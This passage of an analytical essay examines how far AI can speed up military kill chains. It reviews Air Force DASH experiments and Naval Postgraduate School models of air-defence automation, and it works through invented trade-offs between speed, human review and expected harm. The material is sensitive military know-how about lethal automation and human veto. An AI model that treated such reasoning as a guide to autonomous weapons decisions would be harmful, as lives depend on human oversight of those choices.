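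The human score of 48 per cent therefore measures how well people handle unfamiliar problems, and an experienced staff would probably do better on a routine task. The test may still be fair for a war in which staffs must combine weapons they have never worked with. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes a mix of junior and senior operators, so inexperience can explain only part of the result.

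It is also unclear whether the 97 per cent covers the kind of mistake that Claude described. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could do well there without learning to keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

The Air Force did not publish the number of battle managers, the number of plans scored, or the rules for judging a plan viable for any of the three experiments. It also did not say whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. Without the number of plans, nobody can tell how much chance might have affected the 97 per cent. The published result is for the best tool, and the Air Force withheld the companies' names and gave no DASH-3 scores for the weaker tools, so a buyer cannot tell how a typical tool would perform. Nor did the Air Force publish how long people took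 to check the software's plans, the figure most relevant to the speed of a kill chain.

A follow-up in May 2026 combined identifying what was on the battlefield, matching weapons to it and generating plans in one workflow. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes. This is one officer's impression, and his team had also had a week's practice, but a fivefold or sixfold gain is much smaller than the gain in DASH-2, where timing stopped when the software had finished its list. Ohlund said that analysis of the data was continuing. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official account of the latest DASH experiment, gives neither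 timings nor error rates.

### One slow step limits the whole chain

The DASH-2 figures show why a very fast machine may do little to speed up the whole chain. If software cuts planning from 16 minutes to eight seconds and an officer then takes two minutes to review the result, the step takes 128 seconds. It is then 7.5 times faster than before, although the software alone is 120 times faster. The next table repeats the calculation for other review times, and its last column gives the results if the software took no time.

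| Review by a person | Whole step | Gain over 16 minutes | Gain with instant software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 s | 120 times | No limit |
| 30 seconds | 38 s | 25 times | 32 times |
| 2 minutes | 128 s | 7.5 times | 8 times |
| 10 minutes | 608 s | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

Once a person spends two minutes on the review, even infinitely fast software would save almost no more time. In those two minutes, an officer has only 12 seconds for each of ten plans to compare every weapon's sensor with the weather and every aircraft's route with its fuel. At one minute per plan, the review takes ten minutes and most of the gain disappears.

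The officer can shorten the review by looking at fewer plans, or by approving them without adequate checking, which is automation bias. A force can also set a minimum review time. Better software could reduce what the officer has to check, for example by rejecting any infrared weapon in cloudy conditions. But someone would first have to think of that rule, and the general's example suggests that nobody did during the two weeks of programming.

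The same arithmetic applies to the rest of the chain. Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then:

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If planning takes 16 minutes of a 30-minute chain, making it 7.5 times faster reduces the total to just over 16 minutes, which makes the chain about 1.9 times faster. Even if planning took no time, the other 14 minutes would remain, so the chain could be at most about 2.1 times faster. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. If all 13 took equally long, making that step instantaneous would cut their total time by less than 8 per cent.

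Speeding up one step saves no time overall if a longer step runs at the same time. If an aircraft needs ten minutes to get into position and the staff takes nine minutes to plan its attack during the flight, a machine that produces the plan in eight seconds does not make the attack happen sooner. The staff could use the spare time to check the plan, which may be worth more than the speed.

### What machines wait for

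Machines also have delays, some of which faster computers cannot reduce. Eight seconds is trivial in a 16-minute planning task, but in the high-stress air defence case it would take up more than a quarter of the 28 seconds available. A tool that took up to a minute, as some did in DASH-3, could easily finish too late. The programmers did not build these tools for missile defence, so the tools' speeds are not evidence of what a fully automatic defence could do.

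Sensors set a more basic limit. A radar with a rotating antenna scans each direction only once per turn. At 15 turns a minute, that is once every four seconds, so if the computer requires three detections to confirm a track, eight seconds pass between the first and the third. An electronically steered radar, such as the one on an Aegis ship, can return its beam to the same spot within a fraction of a second. But it must still hold the beam there long enough to collect a usable echo, and the time it spends on one part of the sky cannot be used for the others.

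Communication adds delay even when nobody has to read a message. A radio signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km high, and back down, so a request and its reply take about half a second. Encryption, queues and repeated transmissions add to that. A staff planning an attack would not notice the delay, but a system defending a vehicle against a grenade does not have time to wait for a distant computer to reply.

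The longest wait is often for data good enough to classify the target. Suppose a radar measures an aircraft's height with an error of about 100 m, and the computer has to determine whether the aircraft is descending at 10 m/s. If it uses two measurements taken four seconds apart, the error in the rate of descent is about 35 m/s (√2 × 100 ÷ 4), so the computer cannot distinguish a descent from a climb. If the measurements are 40 seconds apart, the error falls to about 3.5 m/s, and the descent is fairly clear. Combining many measurements or using a more precise radar shortens the wait, but a faster processor does not, because the calculation already takes almost no time.

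Software that has to answer within ten seconds must work with weaker evidence than it would have if given more time. Its designers can set a lower probability threshold for labeling a contact hostile, which means more mistaken shots, or keep the threshold high and let some missiles through. A crew faces the same trade-off between speed and accuracy, but the designers have to settle it before the engagement, perhaps years before, without knowing what the radar will show.

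## A model that assigns automation to seventeen steps

If a crew cannot finish in time and has no other way to speed up, someone has to decide which steps to automate. Jones and colleagues built their model of air defence to help with that decision. They split the kill chain into seventeen steps, scored the risk of automating each one, and used the score to set its level of automation. They then converted each level into minutes and simulated engagements to see whether the defence finished before the threat arrived.

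The team had no measurements of how long any of the seventeen steps takes. It derived the times from the deadlines, and several of its findings follow from that choice.

### From a risk score to a number of minutes

The team took most of the steps from the flow charts in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine and simplified them for air defence. The doctrine has no chart for the assess stage, so the team worked out two steps from its text.

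For each step, the team rated from 1 to 5 how likely a machine would be to make an error and how serious the consequences would be. It then looked up the two ratings in a NASA risk matrix, which ranks the 25 possible combinations from 1 to 25. A rank below 6 led to automation level 10, a rank of 6 to 11 to level 7, a rank of 12 to 19 to level 5, and anything higher to level 3.

The model uses a single curve to convert a step's automation level into the time it takes. A step takes 3.43 minutes at level 1, 0.86 minutes at level 7 and 0.09 minutes, or about five seconds, at level 10. The team assumed that the time barely changes between levels 1 and 3 or between levels 8 and 10, and falls in a straight line from level 3 to level 8. These assumptions give estimates of about 3.3 minutes at level 3, 2.1 at level 5 and 1.5 at level 6. The table uses the estimates for levels 3 and 5.

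| Stage | Step | Risk score | Level | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Collect sensor data | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Find | Register a first detection | 2 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Find | Identify an emerging target | 3 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Fix | Request further information | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Fix | Classify the target | 8 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Fix | Locate the target | 8 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Fix | Validate the detection | 11 | 7 | 0.86 |
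| Track | Update the track | 5 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Track | Validate the target | 8 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Track | Check for friendly forces nearby | 21 | 3 | about 3.3 |
| Target | Nominate ways to engage | 5 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Target | Prioritise the target | 14 | 5 | about 2.1 |
| Target | Select the attack | 22 | 3 | about 3.3 |
| Engage | Issue orders | 5 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Engage | Send the command to fire | 15 | 5 | about 2.1 |
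| Assess | Assess the target's status | 7 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Assess | Authorise a second attack | 19 | 5 | about 2.1 |

Only two steps fall into the highest band. The check for friendly forces has the maximum consequence rating, because a mistake could kill people on the defender's own side. Selecting the attack has the highest likelihood of error of the seventeen steps. At level 3, a machine would narrow the options for both steps and a person would choose.

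The score for classifying the target is harder to defend. The team gave a classification error a consequence of 4 but a likelihood of 1, the lowest possible, so the machine classifies the target and tells the operator afterwards. The *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after a mistake of this kind. With a likelihood of 3, the score would have been 19, and a person would have to approve the classification.

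Four students assigned the scores using their own judgement, and they recommended that future users assign their own scores. Their table is also inconsistent in places. For example, it lists issuing orders at level 10, but in the explanation beside it the students recommend level 7, which would add 0.77 minutes.

### The simulation and its results

The simulation ran the threat's flight and the defender's kill chain in parallel. Besides the seventeen decision steps, the chain contained nineteen actions by the network, the sensors and the weapons. These external actions account for the study's six seconds (0.10 minutes) of delay, which includes up to one second for a weapon to react to its orders.

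The defence classified the target while locating it, and validated it while checking for friendly forces. Each of the other steps could start only after the previous one had finished.

Each duration and the threat's flight time varied at random by up to 10 per cent either way, with values near the middle the most likely. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as a success if the defender completed the whole chain before the threat arrived.

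| Version | Levels of automation | Deadline | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stress | 1 for every step | 58.65 min | 100% |
| Moderate stress, levels set by risk | 3 to 10 | 9.72 min | 0% |
| Moderate stress, six steps raised | 6 to 10 | 9.72 min | 100% |
| High stress | 10 for every step | 1.51 min | 83.5% |

In the successful moderate version, the chain took 8.08 minutes on average.

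### The moderate case

The moderate scenario is the most useful of the three because it is the only one in which the risk scores affect the level of automation. The team set every step to level 1 in the low-stress scenario and to level 10 in the high-stress one, regardless of its score.

The twelve steps with the lowest risk scores take 4.93 of the 9.72 minutes available, with 0.63 minutes for the seven steps at level 10 and 4.30 for the five at level 7. This leaves 4.79 minutes, an average of 57 seconds each, for the five riskiest steps: checking for friendly forces, prioritising the target, selecting the attack, sending the command to fire and authorising a second attack. At the automation levels based on their risk scores, these five steps would take about 12.9 minutes in total.

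On the curve, 57 seconds lies between levels 6 and 7. The two parallel pairs save some time and raise the average to about 77 seconds, but even level 6 takes nearly 90. The five riskiest steps therefore cannot all have a veto window as long as the curve implies, let alone wait for a person's approval.

The estimated times also show that the engagement fails during attack selection when automation levels are set by risk. The check for friendly forces ends after about five and a half minutes and prioritising ends after less than eight. Selecting the attack would last until about minute 11, but the missile arrives at 9.72 minutes. In all 1,000 simulation runs, the missile hit during attack selection.

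To meet the deadline, the team raised the automation level of the five riskiest steps and of assessing the target's status. One combination that would reproduce the reported average is level 6 for the friendly-force check and the attack selection, level 7 for prioritising, firing and authorising a second attack, and level 10 for the assessment, though others may fit too. But the lowest level in the successful version was 6, so by the team's own scale no step waited for a person's approval, and people could at most veto an action. Jones and colleagues nevertheless describe the moderate scenario as keeping a human decision-maker in the loop, with human input for high-risk actions such as selecting the attack.

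Time pressure thus forces automation on the steps whose high risk scores are a reason not to automate them. The low-risk steps cannot save much more time, because seven of them are already at level 10. Raising the other five from level 7 to level 10 would save about 2.3 minutes, or 3.85 minutes if the steps did not overlap. The team raised only one of the five, so it could have saved more time this way. With all five at level 10, the five riskiest steps would have about 1.7 minutes each, which is enough for a veto window at every step but not for approval at every step. However, a machine would then classify targets without having to tell anyone.

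The team concluded that defenders may have to accept more risk to stop a faster threat, and that the automation they need may exceed the limits set by doctrine. But the report's opening summary claims that full automation can lower the risks in high-stress scenarios. Both claims can be true if the risks in the summary include the missile getting through. However, the team scored only the danger of a machine's error, and used the same scores whether the defender had an hour or 90 seconds. The model therefore cannot show whether making a careful decision late is worse than making a careless one quickly.

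### Step times that come from the deadlines

To get the human time per step, the team assumed that people working without automation could only just defeat the low-stress threat, and divided 58.65 minutes equally among seventeen steps. This gives 3.45 minutes each, though the curve starts slightly lower, at 3.43. For the machine time, the team assumed that a fully automated system could only just defeat the high-stress threat, and divided 1.51 minutes the same way, which gives 0.09 minutes. The team discloses this method in the report and explains that published data on decision times were scarce.

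The equal split produces some odd results. In the fully manual version, collecting sensor data takes a person as long as choosing how to attack, although a person can't do a radar's work at all. A machine takes five seconds to request further information, even though the request is a single automatic message.

The model's 3.45 minutes per step is roughly right for some work and far too long for other work. Three steps in the target stage take about ten minutes, which is comparable to the 16 minutes that battle managers needed for three plans in the DASH-2 experiment. But the captain of the *Vincennes* took 220 seconds to decide, barely enough time for a crew working at the model's pace to finish one step. His ship's sensors and computers did part of the work, so his time isn't a fair measure of a manual engagement. Still, a manual engagement in the model lasts more than 50 minutes, which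 is too long to describe a ship's crew under attack.

How much this matters depends on the scenario. Fifteen step times lie one after another, because two pairs overlap. To meet the moderate deadline, people would have to average 38 seconds per step:

(9.72 − 0.10) ÷ 15 = 0.64 minutes, or 38 seconds

A trained crew might manage that for many of the steps, in which case the moderate scenario would need much less automation than the team concluded. For the high-stress deadline, the same calculation gives 5.6 seconds per step. People are unlikely to manage fifteen successive steps at that pace, including a check for friendly forces and the choice of a weapon. The conclusion about high stress therefore depends much less on the invented times than the conclusion about moderate stress does.

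The team also tested how sensitive its results were to the way step times vary. It tried three patterns of variation: a fixed spread of 10 per cent, a spread that ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and a skewed pattern in which most steps are fast but a few take very long. With all three, the defence met the high-stress deadline only if automation saved more than about 97 per cent of the manual time. That sounds like a demanding requirement discovered by simulation, but it follows almost entirely from the two deadlines:

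1 − 1.51 ÷ 58.65 = 0.974

Shortening any process from 58.65 minutes to 1.51 minutes means cutting its duration by 97.4 per cent. If the team had chosen a two-hour manual scenario, the threshold would have been nearly 99 per cent, even with the same missile, radar and machine.

The skewed pattern does show that a machine that is usually fast enough may still be too slow on average. Suppose each automated step usually takes 0.09 minutes and never less than 0.08, but can occasionally take as long as half a minute. The average in the team's triangular distribution is then 0.22 minutes, and seventeen such steps take about 3.8 minutes, two and a half times the deadline. A buyer should therefore ask about a machine's slowest responses as well as its typical ones.

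In another test, the team varied the time for each phase of Boyd's cycle by 10 per cent and measured the effect on the total time. Observing had the largest effect, and the team took this as a reason to automate it heavily. But observing contains seven of the seventeen equally long steps, while acting contains four, and orienting and deciding three each. A 10 per cent change to the phase with the most steps is bound to change the total most. If the step times differed, deciding could easily have the largest effect.

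### Why the success rates are not lower

The success rates look too high given that the team set the step times by dividing up the deadlines. In the low-stress case, seventeen steps of 3.45 minutes take 58.65 minutes, which is the full deadline. With small random variations in both the chain and the threat's flight, the defence should win only about half of the runs, but it won all of them in the simulation. In the high-stress case, the six seconds of outside delay push the total past the deadline, yet the defence won 83.5 per cent of the runs when it should nearly always have lost.

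This is because two pairs of steps run in parallel, so only fifteen of the seventeen step times count towards the deadline. The next table compares the two arrangements, using the team's rule that both the step times and the threat's flight time vary by up to 10 per cent. The ranges are calculated with the machine's step time rounded to 0.09 minutes.

| | Low stress, manual | High stress, automated |
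|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 58.65 min | 1.51 min |
| Seventeen steps in a row, plus delay | 58.75 min | 1.63 min |
| Expected success | about 50% | 3 to 7% |
| Fifteen steps in a row, plus delay | 51.85 min | 1.45 min |
| Expected success | practically 100% | 80 to 88% |
| Reported success | 100% | 83.5% |

The calculation with fifteen steps fits both results. Jones and colleagues describe the parallel steps in their chapter on the system's architecture but do not connect them to the success rates. They suggest only that the high rates may be due to their assumptions and open-source data.

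The outside delay of about six seconds also explains why the manual defence, at 100 per cent, appears to do better than the automated one, at 83.5. Both use fifteen seventeenths of the deadline, or 88 per cent, for their steps. The delay adds almost nothing to an hour-long manual engagement, but it brings the automated one to about 96 per cent of its deadline. Because a threat can arrive up to 10 per cent early, the automated defence sometimes runs out of time, while the manual defence never does.

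The failures therefore come almost entirely from the assumed variation in the missile's flight time. If the missile always took 1.51 minutes, the automated defence would almost never lose. It would win about 95 per cent of the runs if the flight time varied by up to 5 per cent, and about 67 per cent if it varied by up to 20 per cent. The team calls its assumed variation of 10 per cent an engineering rule of thumb. The 83.5 per cent figure does not represent an automated ship's chance of surviving an attack by a hypersonic missile.

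### What the simulation leaves out

The team assumed that sensors detect every threat at their maximum range and that every shot destroys its target. In the model, threats fly straight at constant speed, one at a time, and the sensors stand next to the weapons. The software could not simulate simultaneous engagements or a missed first shot. "Success" in the results therefore means only that the defence finished its steps in time.

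The model also defines finishing oddly. A run succeeds only if the defence has assessed the target and dealt with the authorisation of a second attack before the threat arrives, even though the first shot never misses. Yet the model allows no time for the interceptor to reach its target. The high-stress result changes completely if we count only the thirteen consecutive steps up to the command to fire and subtract the interceptor's flight time from the time available. With an intercept 50 km from the ship, 28 seconds remain for decisions. Thirteen automated steps of 5.3 seconds take 69 seconds, so the fully automated defence would fire about 40 seconds too late in nearly every run.

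It would need to average about two seconds per step to fire in time. Software may well do most of the steps faster than that, though sensor limits would still apply. But the team did not test any software, so its 83.5 per cent figure is not evidence for or against this.

The same correction changes the moderate scenario less. After the interceptor's flight and the outside delay, 8.68 minutes remain, and the low-risk steps before the shot use 2.35 of them. That leaves about 95 seconds for each of the four riskiest steps before the shot. If the team's curve is roughly right, this is enough for a veto window but still too short to wait for a person's approval at all four steps.

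The network is another weak point, because all data between the decision system and the sensors and weapons passes through it. In the high-stress scenario, the chain finishes on average only about three and a half seconds before the deadline. If the ten network actions all happen in sequence, an extra third of a second on each would use up that margin. The report mentions an earlier Army decision aid that proved unusable because of its size and the network's limited bandwidth. It recommends a separate study of network delays, but the simulation assumes that every message takes a quarter of a second.

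The model's most serious omission is that automation never causes an error. Raising a step's level shortens the step and has no other effect, so more automation can only improve the success rate. The risk scores have no effect once the team has chosen the levels. A version scores better when a machine checks for friendly forces at level 10 than when an officer does, even if the machine overlooks a friendly aircraft.

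If each of the seventeen automated steps were right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all seventeen would be right in only 84 per cent of engagements. Since 83.5 per cent of engagements finish in time, about 70 per cent would be both on time and free of error. Some errors would be harmless and later steps would catch others, so the real loss could be smaller. But the simulation would count shooting down a misclassified airliner as a success if the missile hit it in time.

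Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, took up the safety question at the same school. The four members of the 2020 team appear among the student participants. The study found that AI in weapons decisions brings new failures whose causes may be hard to detect, predict or prevent, because such systems can behave in unexpected ways as they adapt, depend on representative and uncorrupted data, and need operators who trust them to the right degree. The published summary gives no failure rates, so it does not provide the error term missing from the 2020 model. It suggests, however, that errors in separate steps may not be independent, since one corrupted data set could cause errors in several steps at once.

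The 2020 team recognised many of its model's gaps. Its first recommendation for further work was to obtain realistic human decision times. It also called the single time curve an oversimplification and proposed a separate curve for each step, along with better models of the threats' flight and simulations with several targets. If measured times and error rates replaced the assumptions, analysts could use the same structure to compare a faster chain with a more accurate one.

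### Matching AI methods to the steps

Jones and colleagues also suggested a technique for each of the seventeen steps. For five of them, they proposed little more than an automatic trigger. For example, once the system has chosen an attack, it can send the command to fire without further reasoning. This makes the command to fire one of the easiest steps to automate, although it has one of the higher risk scores. Classifying the target takes much more reasoning because the system has to combine uncertain evidence and compare it with its information about threats.

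Six other Naval Postgraduate School students continued this part of the work under the same adviser in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021). They expanded the 2020 list from seventeen steps to 28 functions. The additions include separate functions for verifying the rules of engagement, working out how much time is available, and tracking the defender's own weapon. These matter because an unlawful shot, a misjudged deadline or a lost interceptor could each ruin an engagement.

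Burns and colleagues also objected that the earlier team had tied each phase of Boyd's cycle to particular steps of the kill chain. In their view, every function contains a whole cycle. An operator who classifies a target has to gather evidence, interpret it, decide and record the result. If they are right, the finding that observing matters most means even less, because observation occurs throughout the chain.

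Johnson, Green and colleagues published the journal version, *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, in March 2023. They compared eight machine learning methods for each function, using four questions: what kind of output the function needs, what kind of training suits the available data, how far people must be able to follow the machine's reasoning, and how many input variables there are. On each question, a method scored +1 if it suited the function well, 0 if it was usable but not ideal, and −1 if it was unsuitable, so totals could range from −4 to +4.

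The team decided that the step of confirming a weapon has hit should output groups of similar data, and that people had to be able to follow the reasoning. Clustering, which sorts data into such groups, scored the full 4 points. Logistic regression and association each scored 1. Neural networks, which learn complicated patterns through many layers of calculation, scored −1, partly because their reasoning is hard to explain.

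Only four of the eight methods came first for any function:

| Best-scoring method | What it does | Functions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Groups similar data | 11 | First detection, locating, tracking, confirming impact |
| Association | Finds if-then rules in data | 7 | Validating the target, checking for friendly forces, verifying the rules of engagement |
| Linear regression | Predicts a quantity | 6 | Judging urgency, setting priorities, working out the time available |
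| Logistic regression and association, tied | Logistic regression predicts a category | 4 | Classifying and identifying the target, selecting the attack |

The authors acknowledge that their scores are subjective. They did not train any systems or measure speed or accuracy. All four questions carry equal weight, so a method that fits the available data poorly can make up for it by being easy to explain. The map can help engineers decide what to try first, but it does not provide a better figure than the five seconds per automated step assumed in the 2020 model.

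Some of the matches are doubtful. Association discovers rules by searching data, but commanders write the rules of engagement in advance, so a machine that checks them needs to apply existing rules. The list also omits the filters that radar engineers have long used to predict a target's next position, so clustering may be the best of the eight methods for tracking and still be worse than what ships already have.

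Burns and colleagues wanted to go beyond the 2020 study by considering the quality of decisions as well as the time they take. They pointed out that a good decision can turn out badly and a poor one can turn out well, so the outcome alone is an unreliable measure of quality. An officer who holds fire on weak evidence may have decided correctly even if the aircraft later attacks. But none of the four scoring questions measures how good a method's decisions would be.

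Johnson and colleagues also note that their map depends on a design in which separate methods perform separate functions. A single neural network that turns raw radar data into a classified track would perform several of the functions at once and would have no obvious place among the 28.

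## Choosing which steps to automate, for one target and for many

In their moderate scenario, Jones and colleagues set the levels of automation by risk first and corrected them for time afterwards. A more systematic method deals with risk and time together:

choose a level for each step so that total expected harm is as small as possible, subject to total time ≤ time budget

Choosing which steps to automate is a knapsack problem, which means finding the best combination of items that fits within a limit. Here the limit is the time available, and the best combination is the one with the least expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of each mistake multiplied by its severity, summed over all possible mistakes.

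### An invented example

The numbers below are invented and describe no real system. A person or a machine performs each of four consecutive steps. "Added harm" is the extra expected harm per engagement, in arbitrary units, if the machine does the step.

| Step | Person | Machine | Time saved | Added harm | Harm per second saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | 25 s | 2 s | 23 s | 4 | 0.17 |
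| Check for friendly forces | 20 s | 1 s | 19 s | 9 | 0.47 |
| Choose a weapon | 15 s | 1 s | 14 s | 1 | 0.07 |
| Authorise the shot | 10 s | 1 s | 9 s | 6 | 0.67 |

People need 70 seconds for the whole chain and machines need five. There are only 16 ways to divide the four steps, so it is easy to check them all. These are the best ones:

| Time budget | Steps to automate | Time taken | Added harm |
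|---|---|---|---|
| 70 s | None | 70 s | 0 |
| 50 s | Identify | 47 s | 4 |
| 40 s | Identify, choose weapon | 33 s | 5 |
| 30 s | Identify, choose weapon, authorise | 24 s | 11 |
| 20 s | Identify, choose weapon, check friendly forces | 14 s | 14 |
| 10 s | All four | 5 s | 20 |

When 30 seconds are available, the machine authorises the shot. When only 20 are available, a person authorises it and the machine checks for friendly forces instead. With identification and weapon choice automated, the chain takes 33 seconds. Also automating authorisation cuts this to 24 seconds, which meets the 30-second limit but not the 20-second one. Automating the friendly-force check instead cuts it to 14 seconds, even with a person authorising the shot.

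Steps can therefore leave the automated set as well as join it as time gets shorter. The machine should choose the weapon at 60 seconds, for example, the person at 50 and the machine again at 40. A designer who ranks the steps once and automates further down the list for each faster threat would miss this. But a crew whose jobs change with every type of missile may make mistakes as a result. A force might prefer to automate the same three steps at 30 seconds as at 20, which would add three units of harm at 30 seconds but spare the crew the switch.

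One rule of thumb is to automate steps in order of added harm per second saved (the last column of the first table), lowest first, until the chain fits the available time. This finds the best answer at 40, 20 and 10 seconds. At 50 seconds it automates both weapon choice and identification, for a harm of 5, although automating identification alone would be enough and has a harm of 4. At 30 seconds it includes the friendly-force check, and the total harm is 14 instead of 11. The rule goes wrong because a step can't be partly automated, and the last one added may save far more time than the force needs.

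Longer chains need a computer, which can quickly check all 131,072 combinations for seventeen steps with two options each. With ten levels per step, there are 10¹⁷ combinations, too many to check one by one. *Learning and Optimizing the Efficacy of Spatio-Temporal Task Allocation* (2026) describes a search method for teams of robots. It starts with every robot assigned to every task, which usually gives the best performance but the longest schedule, and removes assignments until the schedule fits the time budget. The method could be adapted to a kill chain by starting with people at every step and automating steps until the chain fits the time budget.

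*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) treats automation as a continuous quantity. More automation lowers operating and oversight costs but makes a failure more likely to lead to harm. The best level is where a small increase would add as much expected harm as it saves in cost, provided the curves for costs and the probability of harm have suitable shapes. A step performed by either a person or a machine has no such curve, so the sets of automated steps in the example change in jumps. The framework's formula also omits any deadline.

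Both tables assume that the harm of automating several steps is the sum of their separate harms. It may be greater for identification and authorisation, because a person who authorises the shot might notice that the machine has misidentified the target. If automating both added another 4 units of harm, the best set to automate at 30 seconds would change to identification and the friendly-force check, with a harm of 13. Anyone using this method on a real chain would have to estimate the harm of such combinations as well as of the separate steps.

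### When holding fire is better

The tables also leave out the option of not engaging. With a budget of 10 seconds, only full automation finishes in time, and it causes 20 units of expected harm. If letting the threat through would cause 15, it is better not to engage. The right level of automation therefore depends on the expected harm of each option as well as the time available.

An interceptor can also miss. Leaving aside the harm from people's own mistakes, the force should engage if:

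added harm < probability that the interceptor works × cost of letting the threat through

With an interceptor that works 80 per cent of the time and a cost of 15, the right-hand side is 12. The force should hold fire even at 20 seconds, where the best set costs 14, but engage at 30, where it costs 11. If the missile is heading for a ship with 300 people aboard and the cost is 100, the force should engage at every budget in the table. A cheap drone flying towards an empty warehouse may justify no automation. A force that holds fire can still use other defences, such as jamming and decoys, which are less likely to kill the passengers of a misidentified airliner.

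### Allowing for slow days

Step times vary, so a chain that fits its budget on average will often be late. With a budget of 50 seconds, the best choice of steps to automate gives a chain that takes 47 seconds on average. If the standard deviation of each human step is a fifth of its average, the three remaining human steps have a combined standard deviation of about 5.4 seconds, and the chain misses the deadline 29 per cent of the time. This assumes that the times are normally distributed and independent, which is optimistic because a confusing target may slow down every step.

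*Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies* (2020) handles the problem by requiring a minimum probability of meeting each deadline. For a 95 per cent chance, the rule is:

average time + 1.64 × standard deviation ≤ time budget

Under this rule, with a 50-second budget the machine must also choose the weapon, which raises the harm from 4 to 5. The reserve is worth that extra unit of harm. If a threat getting through causes a loss of 15 units, being late 29 per cent of the time causes an average loss of 4.3 units, and the reserve removes nearly all of it.

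At 40 seconds the same rule works badly. Automating identification and weapon choice now needs 40.4 seconds including the reserve, so the rule requires automating authorisation too, which raises the harm from 5 to 11. If authorisation were not automated, the chain would be late about 6 per cent of the time, adding a penalty of 0.9 units. A fixed safety margin can therefore do much more harm than the lateness it prevents. It is better to add the penalty for lateness to the harm and minimise the total.

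### Comparing a person with a machine

The harm figures have to come from somewhere. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It needs the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability that there is a failure in the first place. For a defender, the "failure" to detect is a hostile contact. Counting only the costs of mistakes, the comparison comes to:

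expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the probability that a contact is hostile. In another invented case, the machine misses 2 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, while a hurried officer misses 15 per cent and wrongly flags 3 per cent. Every mistake counts as 100 units of harm. In a busy strait in peacetime, where one contact in a hundred is hostile, the average harm per contact is 9.9 units with the machine and 3.1 with the officer. In a war in which half the contacts are hostile, it is 6 units with the machine and 9 with the officer. The two do equally well when about 35 per cent of contacts are hostile. If shooting down a harmless aircraft is five times as bad as missing a hostile one, that figure rises to 73 per cent.

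The same machine can therefore be the better choice one week and the worse one the next, even if its accuracy and the time available stay the same. A crew may also learn to ignore its alarms, including real ones, because about ten out of eleven would be false in the peacetime strait.

A force can also use both, with the machine raising alarms and the officer checking them. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses such pairs when the person and the machine see partly overlapping, noisy evidence. Designers usually set the alarm threshold where the machine performs best alone, but the paper shows that this is not the best setting for the pair. If an officer will check every alarm, the threshold can be set lower, so that the machine flags weaker evidence, as long as the officer can keep up with the alarms.

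Finding the numbers is the hard part. An officer's error rates depend on the time available, so they have to be measured at the pace of the engagement. The proportion of contacts that are hostile depends on the enemy, and nobody knows it in advance.

### Several targets at once

In a raid, the same people must divide their attention among many targets. Suppose six contacts a minute reach one officer, who needs 15 seconds to review each. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports a veto window of about that length for the crews of US Army Patriot missile batteries in Iraq. The officer can review four contacts a minute, so at least a third go unreviewed during the raid. The share will be higher if anyone interrupts the officer or if time runs out before some reviews are finished.

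This is saturation, in which targets arrive faster than the defence can process them. The defence doesn't fail immediately, because contacts can wait. If one arrives every ten seconds and each allows a minute for a decision, every contact waits five seconds longer than the one before it, and the officer still finishes the first ten in time. The decision on the eleventh, which arrives 100 seconds into the raid, comes too late. If each contact allows only 30 seconds, the officer finishes only four in time. A defence that copes well in a short exercise may therefore fail in a longer attack at the same rate.

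The level of automation determines what happens to contacts that nobody reviews. Under management by consent, the system does not fire at them, and under management by exception, it fires at all of them. When one officer has plenty of time, the two can produce the same decisions. In a saturated defence, they differ on a third of the targets, and the officer has no influence over what happens to those.

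Saturation can also force more automation than the time budget for a single target would. In the four-step example, with a budget of 40 seconds, people do the friendly-force check and the authorisation, which together take 30 seconds per target. If one person does both and six targets arrive each minute, that person has ten seconds for each, which is only enough to authorise. The friendly-force check then has to be automated too, and the harm rises from 5 to 14, even though the budget for each missile is still 40 seconds. Three people, two checking for friendly forces and one authorising, could keep the harm at 5, but they would have no time between targets.

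Two officers can review eight contacts a minute, enough for the six that arrive, but each would be busy 75 per cent of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Contacts also arrive in bunches, so some have to wait. If arrivals and review times vary at random in the way that the standard queueing formulas assume, a contact waits an average of 19 seconds for one of two officers, so the wait and the 15-second review together take more than half a minute. A third officer would cut the average wait to little more than two seconds.

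These figures assume that any free officer takes the next contact. If each officer covers a separate sector and the whole raid comes from the north, the northern officer can again review only four of the six contacts. Sharing contacts avoids this, but the officers must then make sure that two of them don't work on the same missile while another is left unassigned.

### Which targets get a person's attention

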